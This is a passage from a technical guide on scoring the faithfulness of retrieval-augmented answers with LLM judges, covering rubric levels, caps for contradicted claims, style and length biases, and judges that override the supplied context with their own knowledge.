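This comes to about 6% for a faultless answer with six claims and 18% for one with twenty. Checkers can also be much less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In the manual check for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only the claims on which both annotators agreed. A harness should therefore confirm each contradiction with a second call, preferably to a different model, before it applies the cap. Most answers won't need the second call, so this adds few calls overall.

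A cap also depends on the judge's ability to tell contradicted claims from unsupported ones. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written software specifications, suggests that adding a label for contradictions reduces consistency only slightly. It has nine LLM judgments for each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. On average, two judgments of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time when the labels were satisfied and not satisfied, and 92.3% when a third label separated contradicted from unsatisfied.

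Weights are a gentler remedy. Each claim gets a number for its importance, and the rate becomes:

> weighted support rate = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

In the medicine answer, weighting the dose at 5 and every other claim at 1 gives 19/24, or 0.79, which is still a 4. The dose would need a weight of 19, as much as all the other claims together, to bring the answer down to a 2. A weight that large is hard to justify except as a way to cap the score.

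Someone also has to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, without considering whether it was true. When they counted only the vital claims, falsifying the key fact lowered the score from 72.8% to 48.7% on questions with a single answer. On open-ended requests, such as a biography, the score fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%, because the model had labeled about 11 of the 29 claims vital. The paper leaves open where numerical weights should come from.

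They also tried flagging any answer in which a vital claim lacks support. On questions with a single answer, this flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of those surely contained real errors, but a flag raised this often is better used to choose answers for review than to set a score.

The severity of an error differs from the claim's importance to the question. A dose mentioned in passing may be unimportant to the question but still do harm if it is wrong. A team that knows its subject can list risky topics in advance, such as doses, prices, deadlines and eligibility, and have the judge mark any claim about them.

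It helps to print the number of bad claims beside every score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows a machine-written motor-racing briefing with the result "6/8 supported, 1 contradicted", so an editor can see how many sentences to fix. Padding the answer with supported claims doesn't lower that count. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports the contradicted and unsupported shares separately from the supported share. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues, describes an exam-marking system that awards points for what is right and deducts points for errors as separate items, so an answer with a mistake doesn't look the same as one that is only incomplete.

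### Five levels, a yes or no, or a fraction

Some tools don't use levels. The *RetrievalGroundedness judge* in MLflow, an open-source evaluation toolkit, returns "yes" if the context supports the answer and "no" if it doesn't, with a rationale that identifies the unsupported statements. This suits a team that only needs to decide whether to release an answer. But the library answer would get the same "no" as an entirely invented one, so the verdict is a poor measure of gradual improvement.

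A plain fraction keeps more detail. The judge in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, gives one point for a supported claim and half a point for a partially supported one, then divides the total by the number of claims. The judge has no label for contradictions. A claim is partially supported if the passages contain related evidence that doesn't fully confirm it, and a judge could read that to include the claim about members under 18. The library answer would then get half a point for a false statement and score 4.5/6, or 0.75. The judge also has to mark trivially true statements as supported, so padding an answer can raise its score.

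Fractional scores can look more exact than they are. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A difference between 0.67 and 0.71 may therefore come from how the extractor split a sentence.

Research has not established a single best scale length. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, for which 1 means identical scores. It was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The order changed between benchmarks, and 0 to 10 had the highest agreement on one of them. Raters could also give fractional scores, so the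 0 to 5 scale had many more than six possible values.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten more recent models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Converted to a scale of 1 to 7, their ratings differed from the human average by 0.44 points per sentence on the fine scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and by 0.55 on the coarse ones (1 to 7 and −3 to 3). Changing only the scale moved one judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the problem, probably because its zero suggests "neutral" instead of a midpoint between harmless and toxic. Longer prompts that described the points on the scale reduced the problem.

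Neither study tested faithfulness or a five-level scale. Their results give a team little reason to worry about whether to use five levels or seven, and more reason to write down what each level means.

A longer scale is of little use if the judge uses only part of it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked answers to the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Other studies report milder versions. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges avoid the ends of a scale, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that judges use a narrower range of scores than people do. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge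 via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one judge may use all five values while another uses only 3, 4 and 5, so a 3 is an average mark from the first and the lowest mark from the second.

Yes-or-no verdicts avoid bunching, but the judge still has to decide what counts as a yes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their judges decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the official answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this overstates their accuracy because the verdicts treated as correct came partly from the judges' own consensus. The types of error varied much more than accuracy did. Wrong answers that the judge had passed made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore report quite different pass rates.

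LLM judges seem to agree closely with people when the questions are narrow and yes-or-no. In *SLR-Eval*, a single LLM judgment agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). Agreement was lower in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, which tests the groundedness judge from TruLens, an open-source evaluation tool. That judge scores each claim from 0 to 3, and its chance-corrected agreement with 11,000 human labels was 0.54. The human labels were only "grounded" or "not grounded", so the test can't show whether the judge's scores of 1 and 2 mean different things.

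The evidence favours asking the judge for narrow labels and having code compute the level from them. Because the judge never picks a number, its scores can't bunch the way Haiku's did, though they can still cluster when a good system's answers mostly deserve 5s. Five levels are useful if people will sort answers by them or treat a 2 differently from a 4. If the only decision is whether to pass an answer, a yes or no is enough.

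### What an average assumes

Dashboards usually show the average score. Averaging treats the five levels as equally spaced, so raising one answer from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 4 to 5. Few teams would agree that those improvements are equally valuable. Suppose one system gets a 4 on every answer, while another gets a 5 on three quarters of its answers and a 1 on the rest. Both average 4.0, but a quarter of the second system's answers are unusable.

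When the levels represent different kinds of fault, an average score may not describe the answers. In Microsoft's version without the question, an answer that contradicts the context gets a 2 and one that leaves out essential details gets a 4. Their average is 3, the level for unsupported additions, which neither answer contains.

Cut-offs on the support rate don't solve this, because the bands differ in width. In Caillaut and colleagues' table, level 5 covers a tenth of the range and level 1 covers three tenths. An average of levels can even rank two systems in the opposite order from their support rates. Suppose system A produces two answers that each have four of five claims supported, and system B produces one with nine of ten and one with three of four:

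| System | Support rates | Average rate | Levels | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.90, 0.75 | 0.825 | 4, 3 | 3.5 |

B has the better support rate and the worse average level, only because its rates fall on the boundaries.

Evaluators can combine the fractions by averaging them across answers or by pooling all the claims. If one answer has one of its two claims supported and another has all eighteen, the average is 0.75. Pooling gives 19 out of 20, or 0.95, because answers with more claims count for more. Users read answers one at a time, so the average is usually closer to their experience, but evaluators should state which method they used.

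Reporting the share of answers at each level, and tracking the share that scores 1 or 2, is safer than reporting an average. If a single number is unavoidable, the share that scores 1 or 2 is easier to interpret than an average.

### A model rubric

In the following rubric, an earlier call has already extracted the claims. The judge receives these instructions:

> You will receive a question, the retrieved context and a numbered list of claims from an answer. Decide whether the context supports each claim. Use only the context as evidence, apart from details that users give about their own situation. Do not reward or penalise style, length or missing information. For each claim, write a one-sentence reason, copy the words from the context that decide the matter, and then choose a label. Choose "supported" if the context states the claim or the claim must follow from it. Choose "contradicted"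 if the context conflicts with any part of the claim. Choose "unsupported" if the context does not contradict the claim but at least part of the claim is missing from it; in this case, leave the quotation empty if no passage is relevant. Whatever its label, mark the claim as critical if it concerns [the team's list, such as fees, deadlines, doses or eligibility]. Do not give an overall score.

Code then assigns the level. People who label answers by hand should use the same descriptions.

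- 5: The context supports every claim.
- 4: The context supports all claims but one, and at least three quarters of the total.
- 3: The context supports at least half of the claims, but the answer doesn't qualify for a 4 or 5.
- 2: The context supports at least one claim, but fewer than half.
- 1: The context supports none of the claims.

The score can't be higher than 2 if any claim is contradicted or any critical claim is unsupported. Before this cap applies, a second judge must confirm the label, and if the two judges disagree, the case goes to a person.

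If the answer contains no factual claims, the score is empty and the harness records why. If the search returned no passages but the answer makes claims, every claim is unsupported except those that only repeat what users said about themselves.

The cut-offs at one half and three quarters are conventions, and a team should adjust them if others fit its own labelled examples better. The top levels depend on the number of bad claims because padding can't change that number. Extra trivial claims can still lift a poor answer to 3, or an answer with one unsupported claim to 4, but they can't lift an answer to 5. Counting bad claims gives long answers more chances to lose a level, so a comparison between a terse system and a wordy one should also include their support rates.

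The rule for answers without claims should have its own line in the rubric because tools handle these answers so differently. The TruLens judge gives an admission of uncertainty the highest score, according to Snowflake, while Microsoft's .NET evaluator returns an error and no score if the answer is empty. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* counts answers without claims as zero. One of its models wrote such short replies to general requests that they averaged 0.1 claims each, and it scored 0.101 on those requests. Leaving out the answers without claims would have raised that score to 0.781. Each report should therefore include the number of answers that had no score.

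For the library answer, with fees on the critical list, the judge's output for the last two claims would look like this:

```json
[
  {"id": 5,
   "reason": "The passage gives no maximum fee.",
   "quote": "",
   "label": "unsupported",
   "critical": true},
  {"id": 6,
   "reason": "Members aged 16 and 17 do pay late fees.",
   "quote": "Only members aged 16 and over pay late fees",
   "label": "contradicted",
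   "critical": true}
]
```

Once a second judge has confirmed the labels, the harness adds the totals:

```json
{"supported": 4,
 "unsupported": 1,
 "contradicted": 1,
 "support_rate": 0.67,
 "level_before_cap": 3,
 "capped": true,
 "score": 2}
```

Storing the uncapped level lets the team see how often the cap lowers the score and recalculate old results if the rule changes.

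## Keeping style and completeness out of the score

Under the model rubric, the judge should not reward or penalise style, length or missing information. Readers care about all three, but a faithfulness score that includes them is hard to interpret and easy to inflate.

### Why one score should measure one quality

Suppose a judge rates support, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5 and reports the average. A polished answer with an invented fee might get 2, 5 and 5, which averages 4.0. A clumsy, incomplete answer that the context fully supports might get 5, 3 and 2, which averages only 3.3 and ranks it below the answer with the invented fee.

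An average can also hide changes between versions of a system. If a new version writes more clearly but makes more unsupported claims, its average may stay the same. Chen and colleagues call a rubric with one overall verdict "holistic" and one that scores each quality separately "analytic". They note that a single score gives little insight into why a model succeeded or failed.

A team trying to raise a mixed score may also improve the wrong thing, since polishing prose is often easier than preventing made-up claims. Even measures meant only for faithfulness can reward empty wording. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases such as "the document discusses" to machine-written summaries. Scores from several specialised checkers rose by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about as much as they did when people corrected real errors. In one hand-picked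 case, a checker's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence saying that the summary matched the document. Scores from a prompted GPT-4o-mini judge barely changed with such additions.

A team can report faithfulness, completeness, relevance and clarity as separate scores and set a minimum for each, so that good prose can't make up for an invented fee. The other qualities matter because users experience the whole answer. A supported reply is of little use if nobody can follow it, and a system can raise its faithfulness score by saying very little. These are also the arguments for a combined score, but they only justify measuring the other qualities.

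### GroUSE

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can keep such criteria apart. It used six criteria to score answers based on supplied documents. Relevancy and completeness are scored from 1 to 5. Faithfulness is pass or fail, as are three criteria about refusals, which check whether the system declined a question it could have answered, answered one it should have declined, or added unrelated facts to a refusal.

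The benchmark contains 144 unit tests, which are small cases with known correct scores. It has nine questions with 16 variations each. One question asks how Pluto and Neptune are related, and the documents support the answer that Pluto completes two orbits for every three of Neptune's. Four of the variations show how the criteria should move independently:

| Answer | Relevancy | Completeness | Faithfulness |
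|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Adds an irrelevant fact from the documents | Below 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Leaves out relevant information | 5 | Below 5 | Pass |
| Distorts what a document says | 5 | 5 | Fail |

Ragas failed some of these tests. It gave one answer about Pluto a faithfulness score of 0.75 because, according to Muller and colleagues, the answer included irrelevant facts. The documents supported all of them, so the score should have been 1.

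Muller and colleagues' own judge uses a separate prompt for each of the main criteria. With GPT-4, it passed 95% of the tests, close to the 96% for people. Their faithfulness criterion also covers citations, so a supported claim fails if its citation is missing or wrong. A team that wants to measure support alone would need to score citations separately.

One of their results shows that a judge's total pass rate can rise while its pass rate on faithfulness falls. With all the criteria in one prompt, Llama-3 8B passed 40% of the tests. Training it on GPT-4's judgments raised that to 81%, but its pass rate on the faithfulness tests fell from 57% to 53%.

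### How style moves judges' scores

Ramprasad and Wallace also took summaries with known errors and compared how faithfulness scores changed when humans corrected the errors and when GPT-4 rewrote the summaries in ways meant to leave the facts unchanged. A good measure's scores should change after the corrections but not after the rewrites. The GPT-4o-mini judge met this standard fairly consistently, but some specialised checkers' scores changed more after the rewrites than after the corrections.

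This is encouraging for LLM judges, but *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) found strong formatting preferences in newer models. The judges saw the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet in front, and had to choose the more faithful one. The table shows how often they chose the bulleted copy.

| Judge | English answers of 1–2 words | Turkish answers of 16 or more words |
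|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |

The two copies always appeared in the same order, so some of these preferences may be for a position instead of a format. A forced choice also magnifies tiny preferences, and a judge that scored the copies one at a time might give both a 5. Still, DeepSeek's reversal is a reason not to test a judge only on short answers.

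Studies of overall quality have found similar effects. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five older models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

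The effect of length varied more. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer versions, with bias scores of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones at −0.12. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. That is reasonable for overall quality, but a faithfulness judge shouldn't penalize an answer for leaving content out.

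An answer's tone may also influence the judge. Among the answer attributes tabulated in *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness has the strongest link with judges' preferences, ahead of formatting and verbosity. Assertive answers may also be better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that tone caused the preference. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the related risks that a judge may reward politeness or trust an answer more because it cites sources. Trust in citations is a particular concern for retrieval-based systems, whose answers often include them.

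### Criteria that leak into one another

How well an answer does on one quality can also affect a judge's score for another, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

The size of the halo effect is hard to establish because good writing tends to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the effect from these real correlations in essay marking. Across 12 LLM judges, the leftover correlation between criteria averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. But for the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.59 depending on how the researchers fitted their statistical model, so the study can't settle whether the halo effect is worse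 in LLM judges than in people.

One precaution is to judge each criterion in its own call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does by default. In GroUSE, Llama-3 8B passed 69% of the tests with separate prompts, compared with 40% with a single prompt for all criteria. Most of the gain came from criteria other than faithfulness, since its pass rate on faithfulness only rose from 57% to 60%.

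### Is an instruction enough?

A prompt can exclude style by never mentioning it. The judge in *Play Favorites* (2025) only rates how much of an answer is faithful to the context, on five levels from none to all. Bedrock's prompt explicitly tells the judge to ignore bad grammar and missing information. This is safer, especially for omissions, which Microsoft's rubric penalises at level 4.

Instructions help but don't fully solve the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that warning judges that phrases of doubt or certainty could be deceptive reduced the effect of those phrases but didn't eliminate it. In Soumik's study, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the Markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detailed instructions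 were also of limited help when judges disregarded a reference answer.

It is more reliable to remove the style before the judge sees it. Code can strip out headings, bold type and bullets. Extracting the claims removes even more, because the judge in the model rubric receives a plain numbered list instead of the answer. But the extractor still sees the answer, and might split a bulleted list into more claims than a sentence with the same facts, so the whole process needs testing, including the extraction.

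### The rewrite test

Any team can check for style effects by rewriting answers without changing their claims. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates a version of this test with reformatted, paraphrased, longer and shorter answers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few dozen real answers, both good and bad. An answer that already scores 5 can't show a bias that raises scores.
2. Rewrite each one in several styles, such as plain prose, bullets, clumsy English, a warm tone and a wordy version that adds no facts.
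3. Check that every version makes the same claims.
4. Score the original at least twice to measure how much scores vary between identical runs.
5. Score the rewrites and compare the differences with that variation.

The third step is easy to skip. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had three graduate students compare 250 pairs of original and altered answers on four qualities, including factual consistency, to check that people considered them equivalent. Reading even a small sample helps. A wrong setting in Ballı's software once cut some machine-written answers to about two words. This created a false 32-point gap between a judge's accuracy in Turkish and in English, which held up when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers. If a fraction p of the rewrites is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one faulty rewrite is:

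> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 30% faulty, 13 rewrites give a 99% chance of finding one. With 10% faulty, it takes 44.

Here is a made-up example with eight answers, A to H, and a judge that scores from 1 to 5:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, first run | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Plain, second run | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.38 |
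| Bulleted | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.13 |

Judging the plain version again changed one score and moved the average by about 0.1. Compared with the first run, adding bullets raised five scores, lowered none and raised the average by about 0.6. If bullets made no difference, each changed score would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the chance of all five rising would be (½)⁵, or about 3%. The increase is probably a style effect, though a real test should use more answers. The team could strip the bullets before judging and run the test again.

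A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass this test, so the team also needs edits that should change the score. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes one that alters the numbers in an answer. If an answer that the context fully supported still gets a 5 after this edit, the judge isn't checking the facts.

BabelJudge also deletes sentences from the end of an answer, which can show whether completeness affects the score. But deleting a supported claim from a flawed answer lowers its support rate even if the judge makes no mistake. If the library answer lost its claim about the 21-day loan, its rate would fall from 4/6 to 3/5. Answers whose claims are all supported avoid this problem, since their rate should stay at 1 as long as one claim is left.

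### Hedging belongs to the claim

Even when the rubric excludes tone, the extractor must keep words that express doubt, such as "may", "usually" and "in some patients", because the rule on overstated certainty still applies when an answer turns "may cause" into "causes".

Other hedges describe the writer's confidence. "I'm not sure, but the loan lasts 21 days" still claims that the loan lasts 21 days, which the library's rules support. The judge should label the claim about the loan and ignore the hedge.

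| Context | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may cause headaches. | The drug causes headaches. | Unsupported |
| The drug causes headaches. | The drug may cause headaches. | Supported |
| The drug causes headaches. | I'm not sure, but the drug causes headaches. | Supported |
| The drug causes headaches. | Nobody knows whether the drug causes headaches. | Contradicted |

The second answer is weaker than its source but follows from it. The fourth is a claim about what is known, and the context conflicts with it.

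Some LLM judges reject correct answers because they express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident" to 2,000 answers without changing their content. The judges had to decide whether each answer matched a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their original form, but only 73.7% with expressions of doubt added. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. People were about 87% accurate either way.

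In another part of the study, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When the correct response sounded unsure and the incorrect one sounded certain, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell from 93% to 90%. These models date from 2024, and the study didn't ask judges whether retrieved passages supported a response, so a team should add phrases expressing certainty and uncertainty to its own rewrite test. If the judge marks down honest doubt, the team may end up training its system to sound certain.

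A team can track how confident its answers sound with a separate score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt that rates assertiveness from 0 to 1 and ranks hedges by strength, with "almost certain" above "very good chance". If the assertiveness score rises while the faithfulness score stays the same, the answers sound more confident but are no better supported by the retrieved context.

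## Making the judge rely on the context alone

The model rubric tells the judge to use only the context as evidence. This may not work, because a language model can't turn off what it learned in training. It processes the instruction with the same network that stores how libraries, medicines and refunds usually work. The risk that the judge will rely on this stored knowledge is greatest when the context differs from the answer it would give without a passage.

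### Two opposite errors

A judge can wrongly pass a claim that is true but missing from the context. Suppose the library does limit late fees to $10 per book, and the judge learned this from the library's website during training. The judge should still label the claim about the limit "unsupported", because the context doesn't mention it. Passing the claim would make the faithfulness score too high.

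A judge can also make the opposite error and reject a supported claim because it seems false. If the rules allowed loans of 210 days, an answer that repeated the figure would be faithful. But a judge might treat 210 as a misprint for 21 and reject the claim, and the score would then be too low.

Ordinary test cases rarely reveal either error, because when the documents agree with what the judge learned in training, it gives the same label with or without them. A useful test needs documents that contradict what the judge learned.

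### Swapped reference answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues created such contradictions on purpose. Their judges had a simpler task than scoring faithfulness. Each judge received a question, a short reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The questions came from four public datasets: NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (1,000 each) and FreshQA (452). The thirteen judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models.

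The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new answer was one of the same type from another question in the same dataset. For example, the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as Iceland being made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept only swaps that conflicted with the judge's own knowledge.

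They also wrote a candidate answer to match each reference. This gave four pairings:

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect |

The main measure is the difference in accuracy between the first two pairings and the last two:

> accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

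A judge that follows the reference should have a gap near zero. These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
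| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o came close to doing that with swapped references. The breakdown by pairing shows that the reasoning models made a different kind of mistake:

| Judge | Rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer against the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
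| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

The better judges mostly stopped rejecting answers that matched the reference, but they still passed some true answers that contradicted the reference. This error would make a faithfulness judge's scores too high.

Several results suggest that the judges' beliefs caused the errors. When the swapped reference matched the judge's own wrong answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. It was also smaller for plausible swaps, at 22.0 points for GPT-4o on SciQ.

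Lee and colleagues then tried to reduce GPT-4o's gap with different prompts. The table shows the gap on SciQ in points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

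The stronger instruction warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to override the reference. This removed less than a third of the gap for random swaps. Step-by-step reasoning made that gap larger, apparently because it let the model recall the real answer. In one case, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the reference was wrong, the answer should be Shere Khan, and the candidate was therefore incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had overridden the reference in all of them.

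### Is the problem fundamental?

GPT-5's results are the best evidence against Lee and colleagues' claim that this is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Across the four datasets and both kinds of swap, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on average and never by more than 2.8. The problem isn't inherent in using LLMs as judges if one model can nearly avoid it.

Their narrower conclusions are better supported. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and none of the prompts closed GPT-4o's gap. Models trained to reason aren't always safe either. The reasoning version of the small Qwen-3-4B still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps. The weakness varies so much between models that a team has to test the judge it plans to use.

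The study also used short reference answers rather than retrieved passages. A bare "126" gives the judge little reason to override what it learned in training, while a passage adds surrounding details and text the judge can quote. But the judge must first find the right sentence in the passage. The results therefore don't show how large the gap would be for a faithfulness judge.

Models can also rely too heavily on what they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges moved toward earlier scores in the prompt, even when told to disregard them. It concludes that how far a model follows such a signal depends on the task and the signal's form.

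### Passages that contradict the model

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, used passages mostly to test models that answer questions. They first found questions that a model consistently answered the same way. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, an implausible passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

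Models instructed to answer only from the passage were all less accurate when it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its beliefs, and Qwen2.5-14B's was about 46 points lower.

When the prompt instead told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 33.7% with plausible contradictions, where it followed the passage despite the instruction. With implausible contradictions, accuracy was 71.8%. GPT-5.2 seems more likely to follow a passage when it is plausible, much as GPT-4o did better with plausible swaps. Most real documents are plausible, so the 31-point drop probably overstates the everyday risk, though the risk is higher for genuine rules that look like mistakes.

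Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more biased judges. They cite how far GPT-5.2's accuracy fell when the prompt told it to ignore the passage. But that drop shows the model relying too much on the passage, which is the opposite of a biased judge's tendency to rely on it too little. They also note that GPT-5.2 gave a consistent answer on more questions than any other model they tested, so documents would have more of its own answers to contradict.

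Contradictions mattered very little when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, which is a good reason to make a faithfulness judge quote the passage before it labels a claim. Repeating the passage in the prompt also helped models answer from it. More forceful wording was less dependable. Averaged over the tasks, Mistral-7B scored about 4 points higher with a strongly worded prompt than with a weakly worded one, but OLMo2-7B scored 14 points lower.

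Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of GPT-4o as a judge. On 50 answers, its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home. The passage said yes and recommended dangerous remedies, including motor oil, and the answer repeated them. The judge's task was to compare the answer with the reference answer, which was simply "Yes". GPT-4o instead marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful, which is a sensible objection to the advice but not what it was asked to judge.

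### Fixed habits and the names of labels

A judge may also interpret a label in a fixed way. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges that labelled user requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition. Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The judges had apparently been using a standard they already had, which happened to match the written one.

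The researchers then changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including neutral information. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions.

The judges could follow unusual definitions in other circumstances. Most correctly applied a rule that only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Much of the difficulty therefore came from what the models already associated with safety.

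A faithfulness rubric should avoid labels such as "correct", "true" and "accurate", because they can lead the judge to check the facts. "Supported" is better, and a team could also try plain codes such as A, B and C. This study did not test faithfulness labels, so the team should check whether the change helps.

Alloula and colleagues also gave judges explanations of unfamiliar terms. The explanations helped on a dataset of slang and events from after July 2024, but did not consistently help on the multilingual dataset, where most judges probably already knew the terms. A faithfulness judge may likewise follow a company's internal rules more easily than a passage that contradicts a famous fact.

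### A newer test on a five-point scale

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested newer judges on a task closer to faithfulness scoring. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some contained invented names, and others were false because the researchers had swapped in real names, places or dates. Judges then scored each text's faithfulness to its list from 1 to 5.

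Kimi K3 scored texts based on false lists 0.05 points lower than those based on true lists, and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. Both judges read the same texts, so the difference between these figures came from the judges.

On 648 texts that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true lists and 0.16 points for false ones, a bias of 0.19 points towards true lists. This is small on a five-point scale, but it could matter to a team that wants to detect a change of 0.1 in an average.

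Telling the judge which lists were false didn't help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 points and agreed less with the human scores, while Kimi's barely changed. This is a reason to be careful about telling a judge that the context is false, though a general warning that the context may differ from the judge's knowledge could work differently.

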